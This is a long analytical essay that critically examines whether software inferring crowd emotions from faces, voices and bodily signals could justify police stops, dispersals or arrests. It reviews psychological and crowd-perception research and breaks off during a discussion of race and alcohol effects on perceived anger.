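# Automated emotion inference about crowds as a basis for coercive action

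## How software infers a crowd's emotion and how police could act on it

Emotion recognition software assigns an emotional state to people based on their faces, voices, bodies or physiological signals. Group-level emotion recognition assigns a single label, such as "angry" or "negative", to several people seen together. A police force could treat such a label as a reason for coercive action, meaning an official act that limits people's freedom whether or not they agree, such as a stop, search, refusal of entry, dispersal or arrest. Going from the label to the act requires several inferences, and the software makes only some of them.

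Suppose a camera hangs over a demonstration of three thousand people. The software has rated the crowd "neutral" for an hour, then changes the rating to "negative", though nobody has thrown anything or pushed against the barriers. The commander has two vans of officers around the corner and must decide whether to send them in, hold them where they are, or ignore the rating.

Alexander Tarasov and Andrey Savchenko, of Russia's Higher School of Economics, built a system that infers a group's emotion using ordinary street cameras, which hang high and capture only tiny faces. According to *Researchers teach neural networks to determine crowd emotions* (2019), one neural network finds the faces and a second turns each face into a list of numbers that reflect its expression. The program then takes a weighted sum of those numbers and classifies the whole group as negative, neutral or positive, all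 in about a hundredth of a second. The university suggested using it at concerts, football matches and protest rallies to detect changes in the group's emotion in time to prevent conflicts.

Earlier papers had similar aims. Erkin, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy-Preserving Emotion Detection for Crowd Management*, argued that detecting emotions lets event organisers see what crowds are doing and react. *Crowd Emotion Detection Using Dynamic Probabilistic Models* proposes estimating emotion from how people move in surveillance footage, and gives the purpose as "to control the situation". The software in *Emotion-Based Crowd Representation for Abnormality Detection* (2016) first describes the crowd in emotional terms, then uses that description to decide whether the crowd's behaviour is abnormal. *Characterising Behavior and Emotions on Social Media for Safety* (2015) examined written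 exchanges between police and citizens on Facebook and proposed that police departments develop measures of "emotional upheaval" among the citizens they deal with.

A police force with few officers could use this software to learn which of several gatherings is turning hostile and send officers there before anything happens. Commanders already judge a crowd's temper by eye, so they have reason to want a more consistent method.

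### Identity, density and fighting

Emotion recognition can run on the same cameras as several other tools, and evidence that those tools work is no evidence that it does.

Facial recognition identifies people. Live facial recognition software compares passing faces with a watchlist of wanted people, and an officer decides whether to approach a possible match. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), from the British interior ministry, credits the live technology with 962 arrests by London's Metropolitan Police in about a year. An officer who approaches the wrong person can discover the mistake by checking their identity, but has no comparable way to check whether a stranger in a crowd was angry.

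Other tools measure the crowd as a physical mass. *Crowd Scene Analysis using Deep Learning Techniques* (2025) divides the field into counting, detecting and tracking objects, motion, behaviour, anomalies and prediction, with no category for emotion. Nishiyama (2018), in *A new technology of security, an old logic of suspicion*, describes a product from the electronics company NEC that calculates density and flow, compares them with a preset threshold for "normal", and raises an alert when a crowd packs too tightly or stops moving. It does not identify individuals. Measuring density is useful whatever the crowd's mood, because people can be crushed in a cheerful crowd too. But someone still has to decide what counts as abnormal, and Nishiyama gives a troubling example. An NEC booklet illustrated four abnormal crowd patterns. Only "people loitering in groups" represented crime, and it was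 the only picture in which all the figures were dark-skinned men.

Other software looks for acts. In *VESSI*, Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) took one frame per second from surveillance videos. They put a yes-or-no question about each frame, such as whether it showed an act of fighting, to vision-language models, which take images together with text and answer in text. A "yes" sent the frame to a human reviewer and did not count as a finding that a crime had occurred. Reviewers may well disagree about a blurred frame, but their disagreement is about whether an act took place in front of the camera.

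Scream detection is a borderline case of inferring emotion from sound. Flock, a US surveillance company, offered a feature that alerted police to human screaming, then dropped it after a public backlash (Wilkins, 2026, *In Light of Overwhelming Backlash, Flock Cancels Creepy Audio Surveillance Feature*). Detecting a scream does not establish whether the person is terrified or enjoying a fairground ride.

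The Home Office consultation puts emotions and actions into one category, "inferential" technology, which analyses the body and its movements to infer something about the person. Its example is software that alerts a police station when someone repeatedly paces a known suicide spot. The category therefore covers both detecting visible behaviour, such as pacing, and guessing the intention behind it. In its response, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the government said it intends to legislate for biometrics, facial recognition and "similar technologies".

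### From movement to feeling

Getting from camera footage of a crowd to police action takes four inferences: from how a person's face or body moves to what that person feels, from individual feelings to the crowd's mood, from that mood to what the crowd will do, and from that forecast to an act that officials can justify. Group-emotion software makes the first two, sometimes in a single calculation. The police commander usually makes the other two, perhaps without noticing.

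Faces are the most familiar input for inferring what a person feels, but developers also use posture, voices and the words people post online. Some cameras also estimate heart rate. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) describes one that the firm Tiandy showed at a police exhibition in Beijing. According to the company, it measures the heart rate and blood pressure of up to six people who stand in front of it for about ten seconds. Tiandy recommends it for the waiting area of an interrogation suite. People in a march would not stand still that long, and the marching itself could raise their pulse.

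Researchers often place emotions on two scales, valence (negative to positive) and activation (calm to excited). Anger and fear are both negative with high activation, while grief is negative, usually with less activation. The label "negative" therefore fits a furious crowd, a frightened crowd and a funeral procession, which a commander would want to treat very differently.

This inference holds only if people who feel an emotion usually show it and people who appear to show it usually feel it. Both conditions would have to be met at a demonstration, where people squint into the sun, chant and shout to be heard.

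Researchers score a system's output against a ground truth, the answer they treat as correct. This can be a self-report, in which people say what they felt, or an observer label, an emotion assigned by someone who watched them. Observer labels are much easier to collect, and most large datasets contain only these. For *GAViD*, for instance, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) had three people watch each of about five thousand short YouTube clips of groups and took the majority's label as correct. A fourth person broke ties, and the researchers discarded clips that still had no majority. Nobody asked the people in the clips what they felt, so software that scores well on such data is good at predicting what emotion viewers will attribute to a group.

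How much this matters depends on how far observers' labels diverge from people's ratings of their own emotions. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained models on podcast speech labelled by observers, then tested them on monologues whose speakers had rated their own emotions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the best audio model for activation reached 0.48 against observers and about 0.03 against the speakers themselves. Agreement with speakers was higher for valence, at around 0.3 for most models and as high as 0.8 when the subject had great personal significance for the speaker. Protesters presumably care about their subject too, but the models that reached 0.8 used a transcript of what each person said, which a camera over a square does not have. The comparison is also somewhat unfair because each speaker gave one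 rating for a whole monologue of about two minutes, and feelings can shift in that time.

A similar pattern appears with images. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026), which examined people working with a robot, a vision-language model's descriptions of emotion had a similarity of 0.860 to those of human observers and 0.693 to people's own reports. The two figures come from separate studies, and participants reported their feelings only after the task, so memory may explain part of the gap. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) found that outside readers' labels for social media posts matched the writers' own better for some emotions than for others.

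A commander could reply that if angry-looking crowds turn violent, it hardly matters what anyone in them feels. This position is coherent, but a commander who takes it gives up the claim to know what people feel. The argument then depends entirely on showing that a crowd's angry look predicts violence.

### From people to a crowd

To label a crowd's emotion, software needs a rule for combining people, and designers can choose among several. Tarasov and Savchenko's program adds up the faces. *Incorporating Scene Context and Semantic Labels for Enhanced Group-level Emotion Recognition* (2025) describes a design that merges features of faces and objects with features of the whole scene, so smoke or a row of police shields might change the label even if everyone's face stayed the same. A designer could also base the label on a cluster, so that if thirty per cent of the people stand together and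 their faces score as angry, the software labels the whole crowd angry. These rules can produce different labels for the same crowd at the same moment. It is unclear which rule measures a crowd's mood, or what that mood is supposed to be beyond the feelings of the people present.

Some systems label a group's emotion without predicting any one member's. *Variational Encoder--Multi-Decoder (VE-MD) for Privacy-by-functional-design (Group) Emotion Recognition* (2026) presents such a model and lists misuse in surveillance among the dangers of person-by-person analysis. This approach may help with privacy, but the label still needs to match what people feel.

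Any rule for inferring a crowd's emotion from its visible faces assumes that the people the camera can read resemble those it can't, including everyone who is masked, facing away or at the back. It also assumes that one label can fairly describe the whole crowd. *Taken at Face Value* (2025) gives reason to doubt the second assumption. The study applied computer vision to 37,558 faces in images from twelve waves of protest in ten countries. It found anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise occurring together throughout the protests, with happiness highest on the first day. The software's classifications of these expressions may not match what the protesters felt, but reducing them to a single label would still discard most of what the software detected.

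### From mood to conduct

A crowd can be truly angry and do nothing but shout. People often gather because they are angry at a government or an employer. Anger would work as a warning only if violence followed it clearly more often than it followed other moods, and if the anger appeared early enough for the police to respond.

The share of such warnings that would be correct, called the positive predictive value, also depends on the base rate, which here is the share of demonstrations that turn violent. If two in a hundred do, the base rate is two per cent, and the software could raise a false alarm at any of the other ninety-eight. When violence is rare, the positive predictive value can be low even if the software seldom makes mistakes.

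Direct evidence on this inference is hard to get because it requires recordings that show both a crowd's mood and what the crowd did afterwards. The clips that Kumar and colleagues labelled last about five seconds. They also point out that older crowd collections, such as Violent Flows and PETS, label conduct but not emotion. *Taken at Face Value* links emotion to the size of protests, but the link is unstable. Some emotions went with larger or smaller protests in unexpected directions, and the direction differed by country. Models without time-lagged terms also did better than models with them, which is discouraging for early warning. Violence might be easier to predict than protest size, but someone would have to show that, probably country by country.

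### From forecast to order

What the police may do about a forecast of trouble is a question of law and ethics, even when the forecast is correct. Any action they take needs a legal basis, must be likely to reduce the danger rather than increase it, and should be no harsher than the danger requires. The Home Office holds that any use of inferential technology should be demonstrably "necessary" and "proportionate" to its objective. Sending in officers because of the software's output needs a separate justification, since the Home Office standard covers only the use of the software.

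In Stanley (2019), in *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, the possible consequences of automated video analysis include being flagged as suspicious, "questioned by the police, or worse". The range is wide. In rough order of severity, the commander could choose among:

1. extra patrols, or moving officers closer
2. stopping people to question them or check their identity
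3. searching them
4. refusing entry to a square or station, or changing a march's route
5. ordering the crowd to disperse
6. containment, which means holding people inside a police cordon
7. arrest
8. force, such as batons, tear gas or water cannon

Extra patrols are not strictly coercive, since nobody has to do anything, although a line of officers in helmets may persuade some people to go home. The order of the later measures is also debatable, because a search is harsher for the person searched than a new route is for any one marcher, but the new route affects thousands. False alarms do more harm as the response becomes more severe. A needless patrol wastes an afternoon of police time, while a needless dispersal ends a lawful protest that nobody can hold again under the same conditions.

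A crowd's mood score also doesn't identify individuals, so it gives an officer no way to choose whom to stop, search or arrest. Police could most easily use it for measures aimed at everyone present, such as a dispersal or a cordon, which affect calm people as heavily as angry ones.

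## What laboratory studies show about reading one person's emotion

Psychologists have studied the link between facial movements and feelings for almost a century, mostly by observing one person at a time. Emotion recognition should be easier in a laboratory than on a street because the light is good, the camera is close, nobody wears a mask, and the researcher can ask people what they felt. However, the emotions are probably milder than those at a demonstration, and stronger feelings might show more clearly. Poor laboratory results therefore leave open what a camera could detect in a public square, but they put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to act on its output.

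### How researchers test a facial expression

In a typical study, researchers try to produce an emotion by showing people a photograph or film clip, describing a sad or insulting event, or asking them to recall an episode from their lives. They film the participants' faces and usually ask them what they felt. Then they check whether the expected facial movements accompanied the expected emotion.

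Most studies describe facial movements with the Facial Action Coding System, which lists visible movements by number without assigning them a meaning. The scowl that many researchers regard as the expression of anger combines lowered brows, raised upper eyelids, tightened lids and tightened lips. Coders train for weeks to spot such movements. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that agreement between experts is close to .80 for a single movement, where 1 would be perfect. In *More than just smiling* (Manokara, Teulings and colleagues, 2026), a certified coder needed about 200 hours to code 264 clips, each two to five seconds long.

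Software codes facial movements faster than people do, but it is less dependable outside the laboratory. Barrett and colleagues report that it matched expert coders more than 90 per cent of the time on posed, well-lit faces seen from the front, but that accuracy fell below 83 per cent when researchers tested 38 programs on everyday images in 2017. Newer programs may do better. Even a perfect record of facial movements would not establish what the person felt.

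Emotion is harder to measure than facial expression. No instrument detects anger, so researchers rely on self-report, observers' judgement, or their own assumption that, for example, a spider frightens people. Self-report is the most common choice, but people can fail to notice a feeling or lack the words for it. A poor match between face and feeling could therefore be due to inaccurate reports rather than uninformative faces. That may explain part of the results below, but it would not help the police, who would have no better record of the feeling to check a face against.

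### Reliability, specificity and generalisability

Barrett and colleagues, five scientists in psychology, neuroscience and computer science, asked whether each of six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) has a facial expression that reliably reveals it.

Researchers call an expression reliable if people who have the emotion usually make it, as when angry people scowl. It is specific if people seldom make it without that emotion. A scowl has low specificity for anger if people also scowl when they concentrate or have a stomach ache. Generalisability means that both reliability and specificity hold across studies, situations and populations. High reliability alone proves little, because someone who scowls throughout an experiment will also scowl whenever they are angry during it.

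Software that reads emotion from faces has to infer anger from a scowl. Barrett and colleagues call this a reverse inference and write it as p(anger | scowl), the probability that someone is angry given that they are scowling. Reliability is p(scowl | anger), the probability that someone scowls given that they are angry. The difference between the two depends on specificity, meaning how rarely people scowl when they are not angry, and on how common anger is among the people in view.

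The review counts reliability of 70 to 90 per cent as strong evidence, 40 to 69 per cent as moderate and 20 to 39 per cent as weak. These thresholds are hardly too strict for a decision to stop someone, though one could argue that they are too strict for spontaneous behaviour, because they come from research on how people label photographs of faces. For adults in developed countries, Barrett and colleagues rated the reliability of spontaneous expressions as weak, both in the laboratory and outside it. They could not rate specificity, because most studies don't report how often the face appeared without the emotion. They found no systematic studies of spontaneous expressions in small, remote societies.

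A police force should worry more about the missing figures for specificity than about the weak reliability. Low reliability means overlooking people who are angry, but with low specificity, police could stop people who were wrongly judged to be angry.

### How often angry people scowl

Barrett and colleagues' work is the source of an often-repeated statistic about how often people scowl when angry, which appears in at least three versions. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, which announced the review, Barrett says they do so about 25 per cent of the time. Northeastern University's *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling* gives the researchers' figure as 30 per cent for adults in urban cultures. Barrett's later article in Scientific American gives about 35 per cent.

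*Context Reconsidered* (Barrett, 2022) takes the 35 per cent figure from *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021), a meta-analysis, or statistical pooling of earlier studies. That figure includes people who made only some of the movements of a scowl. The figures of 25 and 30 per cent are harder to tie to a particular calculation. The 2019 review gives an average of 22 per cent across the six emotions, with single emotions ranging from 11 to 35 per cent, so 25 and 30 per cent both fall inside that range. The figures therefore differ partly because of what counts as a scowl and partly because of which studies are pooled. Whichever figure is used, most angry people did something else with their faces, such as crying, smiling, or widening their eyes and gasping.

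### Large for psychology, small for a diagnosis

Durán and Fernández-Dols found that, in studies that looked for the complete predicted expression, it occurred with its emotion an average of 13% of the time. When they also counted partial expressions, the average rose to 23%. They also compared how intensely people reported feeling an emotion with the intensity of the predicted expression. The average correlation was .30, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur together with their predicted expressions.

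These results closely match the averages in the 2019 review (.22 for co-occurrence and .31 for intensity), but Barrett and colleagues took those averages from an earlier version of the same meta-analysis, so the match is not independent confirmation.

Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. They pointed out that the effects are up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76 per cent of the meta-analytic effects previously reported in personality and social psychology. They also objected that Durán and Fernández-Dols had left out designs that compare people with themselves, and had kept studies of amusement out of the main analysis of happiness. They argued that including these would make the effects even larger.

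The objection about study designs has some force, because people's faces differ at rest, and comparing a person's angry face with the same person's calm one removes that source of error. But police watching a street rarely have a calm recording of each passer-by, so a street camera can't reproduce the conditions of the studies that most strongly support a link between facial expression and emotion.

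Barrett replied that Witkower and colleagues treat a better-than-chance effect as if it were strong reliability. An effect can be large by the field's standards and still allow many false positives and false negatives when someone judges a particular person.

A short calculation shows how both sides can be right. Suppose the correlation between how angry people are and how strongly they scowl is .30, and both follow a bell curve. Someone who scowls more than average will then be angrier than average about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. With a correlation of .45, the highest that Barrett and colleagues cite for any single emotion, this rises to about 65 per cent. Reaching 90 per cent would take a correlation of about .95. A correlation of .30 is useful to a psychologist studying whether anger affects the face, since it is very unlikely to be an accident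 in a large sample, but an officer learns very little from it about whether a particular person is angry. Averaging over many faces might cancel some of the error, but not error that all the faces share, such as that caused by squinting into a low sun.

### Why face and feeling come apart

Psychologists disagree about why facial expressions are only loosely linked to emotions. The basic-emotion approach, associated with Paul Ekman, holds that each of a small number of emotions has a typical expression, which evolved as a signal. On this view, expressions vary because people may add to the typical one or leave parts out, and because they follow display rules, the social norms about which feelings to show. Constructionists such as Barrett doubt that typical expressions exist. They see anger, for example, as a category of varied episodes in which people move their faces in whatever way suits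 the situation. They therefore consider the variation part of the emotion itself. A third approach, behavioural ecology, treats facial movements mainly as messages to other people.

Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies of judo fighters that fit fairly well with the idea that facial expressions are messages. The researchers looked for the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the corners of the mouth and is often taken as the sign of real happiness. Only 8 of 55 winners showed it in the first study, all while interacting with someone, and only 25 of 119 did in the second. Facing an audience predicted the smile better than a fighter's reported happiness did. People at a demonstration also have audiences, including friends, opponents, journalists and the police.

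Display rules can't explain everything either. Babies have little ability to hide their feelings, so their faces ought to match the typical expressions more closely than adults' faces do. In one experiment that Barrett and colleagues cite, researchers held one-year-olds' arms still to make them angry. The infants made the supposed anger face 24 per cent of the time and the supposed surprise face 54 per cent of the time. The restraint may have surprised them more than it angered them, and this kind of uncertainty is common when researchers infer an infant's emotion from the situation.

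Supporters of the basic-emotion view can cite cross-cultural evidence. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (2026) reviewed 15 studies of spontaneous expressions, seven of them with children, and found considerable consistency across cultures, particularly for happiness, sadness and fear. Intensity and frequency varied, and people from East Asian groups tended to tone their expressions down. The consistency is evidence against the idea that expressions are arbitrary local customs, but it doesn't show that they are reliable signs of emotion, since people in two countries could scowl equally rarely when angry.

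The theoretical dispute matters less for emotion recognition than one might expect, because the camera records the same face whether a man suppresses his scowl in front of police or feels a kind of anger that never involved a scowl. Theorists would disagree about whether better software could recover the feeling. A basic-emotion theorist might hope to find traces of the typical expression even when display rules suppress it, while a constructionist would say that the software needs to know the situation.

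Recent studies of spontaneous behaviour have had mixed results. In *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences* (2025), people on video calls spoke under conditions designed to make them angry, joyful or sad. They reported large differences in all three emotions across the conditions, but their faces showed no significant difference in anger or sadness. Facial joy did vary, but the speakers showed about as much of it in the anger condition as in the joy condition. People may well smile while telling someone about an infuriating experience, and talking also moves the face.

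### What posed faces can and cannot prove

Faces are weak evidence of emotion, yet people feel able to read them, partly because of how psychologists have tested that ability. In the standard experiment, participants see a photograph of someone posing an expression, such as a scowl, and pick a word from a short list such as anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Barrett reports that 95 per cent of the studies in the leading meta-analysis used this kind of task, and that participants from Western countries gave the expected answer about 85 per cent of the time.

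Much of the agreement comes from the list of answers participants are given. They can't answer "confused" or "has a stomach ache" when those options are missing, and they can guess by elimination. In one experiment Barrett describes, American children learned to match a made-up word, "pax", to an invented expression that resembled a blowfish about as consistently as they matched the supposedly universal expressions to their names. When participants can use any word, agreement drops to weak or moderate.

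Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, separate three questions that this research has often mixed together: which expressions people produce when they feel something, how accurately others infer the feeling, and how others interpret a face regardless of what the person feels. Studies using posed photographs can only show how people interpret faces, because the person in the photograph had no relevant feeling. Yet researchers have often reported the results as accuracy. Four sources supplied the faces for two-thirds of the face-perception studies published between 2000 and 2020, so the field's results also depend heavily on a few sets of exaggerated poses. Dawel and colleagues cite both sides of the dispute over the meta-analysis and describe the link between face and feeling as better than chance but "weak and variable".

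Posed and spontaneous expressions also differ physically. In *The portrait of Dorian Gray*, Straulino, Scarpazza and colleagues (2025) recorded facial movements in three dimensions and found that spontaneous smiles were smaller and slower than posed ones, whether the participants had watched comedy clips or videos of other people smiling. Software that learned from posed smiles could therefore miss real ones. The result also shows that careful measurement can detect regularities in spontaneous expression, at least for happiness and with equipment that street cameras lack.

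### Professional actors and richer models

Ordinary people may be poor at performing emotions, so Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) tested whether people skilled at conveying emotion show the expected patterns. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* used 604 published photographs of well-known actors. Each actor had received a detailed scenario, such as a biker leaving a bar just as someone reverses a Porsche into his motorcycle. Without seeing the photographs, 839 people read the scenarios and rated how strongly each one evoked 13 emotions. Three trained experts coded the faces by hand because software had systematically misread certain movements.

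Actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with at least moderate reliability and specificity. Anger did not meet that standard, although it had the most scenarios (128). The researchers also used an algorithm to group the scenarios without predefined emotion categories. Of the 34 groups with moderately consistent faces, one resembled the textbook expression of fear and another a blend of fear and surprise. None of the others resembled a textbook expression.

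Context also mattered a good deal to viewers. When people judged a face shown with its scenario, other people's ratings of the scenario alone predicted their judgements better than ratings of the face alone did. The label "unlawful demonstration" on an analyst's screen is context of this kind, and could push the analyst towards seeing anger whatever the face is doing.

The study is limited because its photographs were posed and still, so they can't show the timing of expressions, and because good actors may avoid clichés on purpose. The actors portrayed surprise fairly consistently, yet Durán and Fernández-Dols found that the link between an emotion and its predicted facial expression was weakest in people who were actually surprised. This suggests that actors and audiences share a convention for showing surprise that people don't follow closely in everyday life.

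Other psychologists think the problem is too narrow a model of expression. Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner made this argument in an article published alongside the 2019 review. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, they accept that expressions don't match six emotions one to one, but hold that expressions still carry meaning. They propose measuring the face, body, voice and head movements together, and allowing for many more states, such as those expressed by an embarrassed smile or a sympathetic murmur. Cowen and Keltner have since argued from very large collections of photographs, recordings and videos that more than 25 kinds of emotional experience each have a distinct combination of causes and expressions.

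A model that uses more kinds of evidence and covers more emotions would plausibly do better than one that looks for six facial expressions, but Barrett objects mainly to the data. In one of the large studies, English-speaking raters in India labelled 186,744 short YouTube clips, and a neural network trained on their labels then classified faces in more than six million videos. Nobody could check the labels or the classifications against what the people in the videos felt, a limit shared by other systems trained on observer labels.

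Manokara, Sauter and colleagues ran a fairer test because they started from the person who had the feeling. They asked 163 Dutch speakers to describe, alone in front of a camera, episodes in which they had felt each of 22 positive emotions. The participants then picked the few seconds in which they thought they had shown each emotion most intensely. To allow for how much people smile in general, the researchers looked for movements that went with one emotion more than with the others. Nine emotions had a distinct pattern, such as raised cheeks and closed eyes for sexual desire. Eight shared a pattern with another emotion. Hope and inspiration, for example, both went with raised eyebrows. Five, including admiration, had no specific movements.

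This supports the richer view, since a six-emotion model would have put nearly all 22 under "happiness", but it is far from a method for reading strangers. The patterns are group tendencies among mostly young women, in moments the participants had selected for being expressive. The study also left out anger and fear, the emotions that would interest the police most.

### Felt and perceived emotion in speech

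The comparison by El-Tawil and colleagues shows how much the voice can add to the face as evidence of what speakers felt. Their models barely predicted speakers' own activation and only moderately predicted their valence, except when the subject was personally significant.

The researchers first compared the human ratings with each other, using the same measure of agreement as for the models. On the 273 unscripted monologues, observers and speakers agreed at −.04 for activation, which is no agreement, and at .30 for valence. The models had learned from observers, who couldn't tell how activated the speakers felt either. For crowd policing, failing on activation is worse than failing on valence, because activation separates a tense crowd from a merely unhappy one.

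A second collection, of acted conversations, gave much better results. Observers and speakers agreed at .56 for activation and .78 for valence, and the best models reached .53 and .42 against the speakers' ratings. The difference probably comes from how the speakers rated themselves. The people in the monologues did so right after speaking, while the actors did so after watching the recordings, which made them partly observers of themselves. This is a reason for caution about using self-report as ground truth, since a developer could raise a system's score by having people rate themselves later, after watching the video.

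El-Tawil and colleagues also trained their models further on the actors' ratings of their own emotions. This made the audio model worse, and its valence score on the monologues fell from about .26 to .04. Self-reports from acted scenes don't seem to carry over to ordinary speech, so adding them to the training data may not close the gap between felt and perceived emotion.

A language model rated each passage from 1 to 5 for how much it mattered to the speaker, and the researchers checked a random tenth of the ratings for obvious errors. At level 5, the best score for valence was .8 on the monologues and .7 on the acted conversations. At level 4 the scores were .49 and .65, and at levels 1 and 2 they fell to about zero and .25. The high scores should be read with caution because the model that achieved them had also rated the significance, and it may have given high ratings to passages whose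 wording made the feeling obvious. However, two other models did about equally well at level 5 on the monologues, which makes it less likely that the result is an artefact. People probably do reveal more about whether they feel good or bad when they talk about something that matters to them. The researchers did not report activation by significance because the activation predictions were already too unreliable.

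### Heart rate and other bodily signals

People have much less control over their pulse and sweat glands than over their faces, so bodily signals might seem a more reliable guide to emotion. Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, pooled 202 laboratory studies that had induced emotions in healthy adults and measured activity in the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate, breathing and sweating. They looked for a "fingerprint", a pattern of activity that would distinguish one emotion from another, such as anger from fear.

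The body did respond to emotion, with about 59 per cent of the measures rising on average across the emotions. But the pattern of changes did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another, and responses within a single emotion varied widely. Barrett and colleagues note that in anger, the skin's electrical conductance can go up, go down or stay the same. Single studies often report patterns that separate the emotions, but the same patterns do not appear in other studies, even those with similar methods and participants.

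Defenders of fingerprints reasonably reply that a film clip in a laboratory may be too weak to set off the full response. Siegel and colleagues tested a version of this by comparing ways of inducing emotion, such as films and imagined scenes, and found that the method explained little of the variation. They favour the explanation that the body prepares for what the person is about to do, so an angry person about to shout needs a different heart rate from one about to freeze or walk away.

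The meta-analysis did not examine whether bodily signals track general activation, which they may track better than particular emotions. Even if a camera correctly measured the pulse of everyone in a public square, those measurements could not be used to distinguish a frightened person from an angry one.

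## What crowd studies show about collective mood and violence

Police commanders have long judged the mood of crowds by eye, and psychologists have tested how well people can do this, usually by showing them grids of photographed faces on a screen. Other researchers have gone to demonstrations, riots and football tournaments to find out why some crowds turn violent. The photograph experiments can't show what an angry crowd would do, and the studies of violence seldom measure facial expressions. Because the evidence on mood and violence comes from different crowds, linking the two takes some guesswork.

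### Judging the average of many faces

People can glance at a group and form an impression of its average emotion even when they can't remember any single face. Psychologists call this ensemble perception. To test it, researchers typically use a computer to blend a neutral photograph of a person with an angry one, producing fifty images ranked from 1 (neutral) to 50 (very angry). Participants see several images at once and estimate their average intensity. Researchers can easily measure the error by comparing this estimate with the true mean, but the test covers judgments of expressions, not feelings.

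Goldenberg, Weisz and colleagues (2021) found in *The Crowd Emotion Amplification Effect* that observers tend to judge a crowd's average emotion as stronger than it is. In their first study, 50 students saw between one and twelve faces for one second, then adjusted a single face until it matched the average emotion. Their estimates were 2.87 points too high. The error grew with the number of faces and was slightly larger for angry crowds than for happy ones. In a second study with 50 students, estimates were 2.39 points too high overall, and the error was larger when students saw the faces for 1.8 seconds than when they saw them for one.

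A third study, with 50 people and an eye tracker, suggests why. Participants looked at only about three of the twelve faces. They took longer to look away from strong expressions, although these didn't attract their gaze initially, and those who lingered most also overestimated most. Participants' estimates correlated at .45 with the average of the faces they had looked at, weighted by looking time, but at only .26 with the true average of all twelve.

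The amplification in this third study was just 0.73 points, and even the larger errors are under three points on a fifty-point scale. An error of that size would hardly make a calm crowd look furious. The sampling seems more worrying. If people judge a group of twelve faces by looking at three, an officer watching three thousand marchers is relying on a tiny share of them, probably those who are near, loud or facing the right way. *Missing the Crowd for the Faces*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that the researchers mention police officers deciding whether to intervene in a demonstration, but also call for tests in more natural settings. A fair argument for software is that a camera doesn't linger on the angriest face, but this argument fails if developers trained the software on labels from observers who do.

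A single face can skew people's judgement of a group's mood. In *Role of facial familiarity and emotional expression intensity in ensemble emotion perception*, Awad, Emery and Mareschal (2023) showed 28 women the faces of four different people at a time, for three seconds per group. One arrangement had a very happy face (scored as +100), two mildly angry ones (−50 each) and a neutral one. These expressions average to zero, yet participants judged the group as leaning towards the intense face. When they personally knew someone in the group, that person's expression influenced their judgement even if it was mild. An officer who recognises a regular protester in the front row might make the same mistake, although the familiar people in the experiment were fellow students whom the participants had known for at least a year.

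Observers also differ from one another. In *Depressive Tendency Biases Ensemble Perception of Emotional Faces* (Lin, Gong and colleagues, 2025), students with many depressive symptoms judged groups of four faces as angrier than other students did. On a fifty-step scale from angry to happy, their judgements leaned towards anger by 2.91 steps, and the other students' by 1.71. The difference disappeared when the faces stayed on the screen for only a twentieth of a second, so it probably arises when people have time to dwell on what they see, as a control-room operator does.

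All these experiments used faces without a setting. For *Angry Crowd Bias in the News*, McDonagh, Bonagura and colleagues (2025) used 1,972 news photographs of crowds and individuals. First, 248 people rated the anger or happiness visible in narrow vertical slices of each picture. Another 265 people saw each whole picture for one second. Compared with the slice ratings, this second group overestimated the anger of crowds more than that of individuals, but showed no such effect for happy crowds. News photographs are closer to real conditions than isolated faces, but the slice ratings used as the standard were also observers' opinions.

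### Race, gender and alcohol

The original demonstration used only White men's faces. Summerell, Shuttleworth and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of race, gender, and alcohol cues on anger perception*, added women's faces and, in two of their three experiments, Black faces. Before each trial, participants saw a picture of an alcoholic or non-alcoholic drink. The researchers expected crowds to look angrier than single faces, and this effect to be greater for men, for Black people and after a picture of alcohol.

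The table gives the differences in how far participants overestimated anger, in points on a fifty-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Crowd of twelve minus single face | Single faces: Black minus White | Crowds: White minus Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 145 Americans recruited online | +1.36 | White faces only | White faces only |
| 2 | 110 Americans recruited online | +1.13 | +0.57 | +1.71 |
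| 3 | About 140 Australian students | −0.38 | +1.70 | +1.86 |

Participants overestimated anger more in single Black faces than in single White ones, which fits a well-known stereotype. With twelve faces, the pattern reversed, and they overestimated anger more in White crowds than in Black ones. This reversal went against the researchers' prediction and appeared in both experiments that included race. The researchers suggest that participants may have been correcting for their own prejudice when a screen full of Black faces made race obvious, or that "White anger" had become a familiar idea by 2020 and 2021, when they collected the data, but they didn't test either explanation.

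The crowd effect reversed in the third experiment. The students in that experiment were mostly of Asian background, so culture could be the reason, but they also differed from the American participants in age and country. Men's faces looked angrier than women's in the first two experiments, by 0.50 and 1.19 points, but the difference was no larger for crowds than for single faces. The pictures of alcohol had an effect only on single faces in the second experiment.

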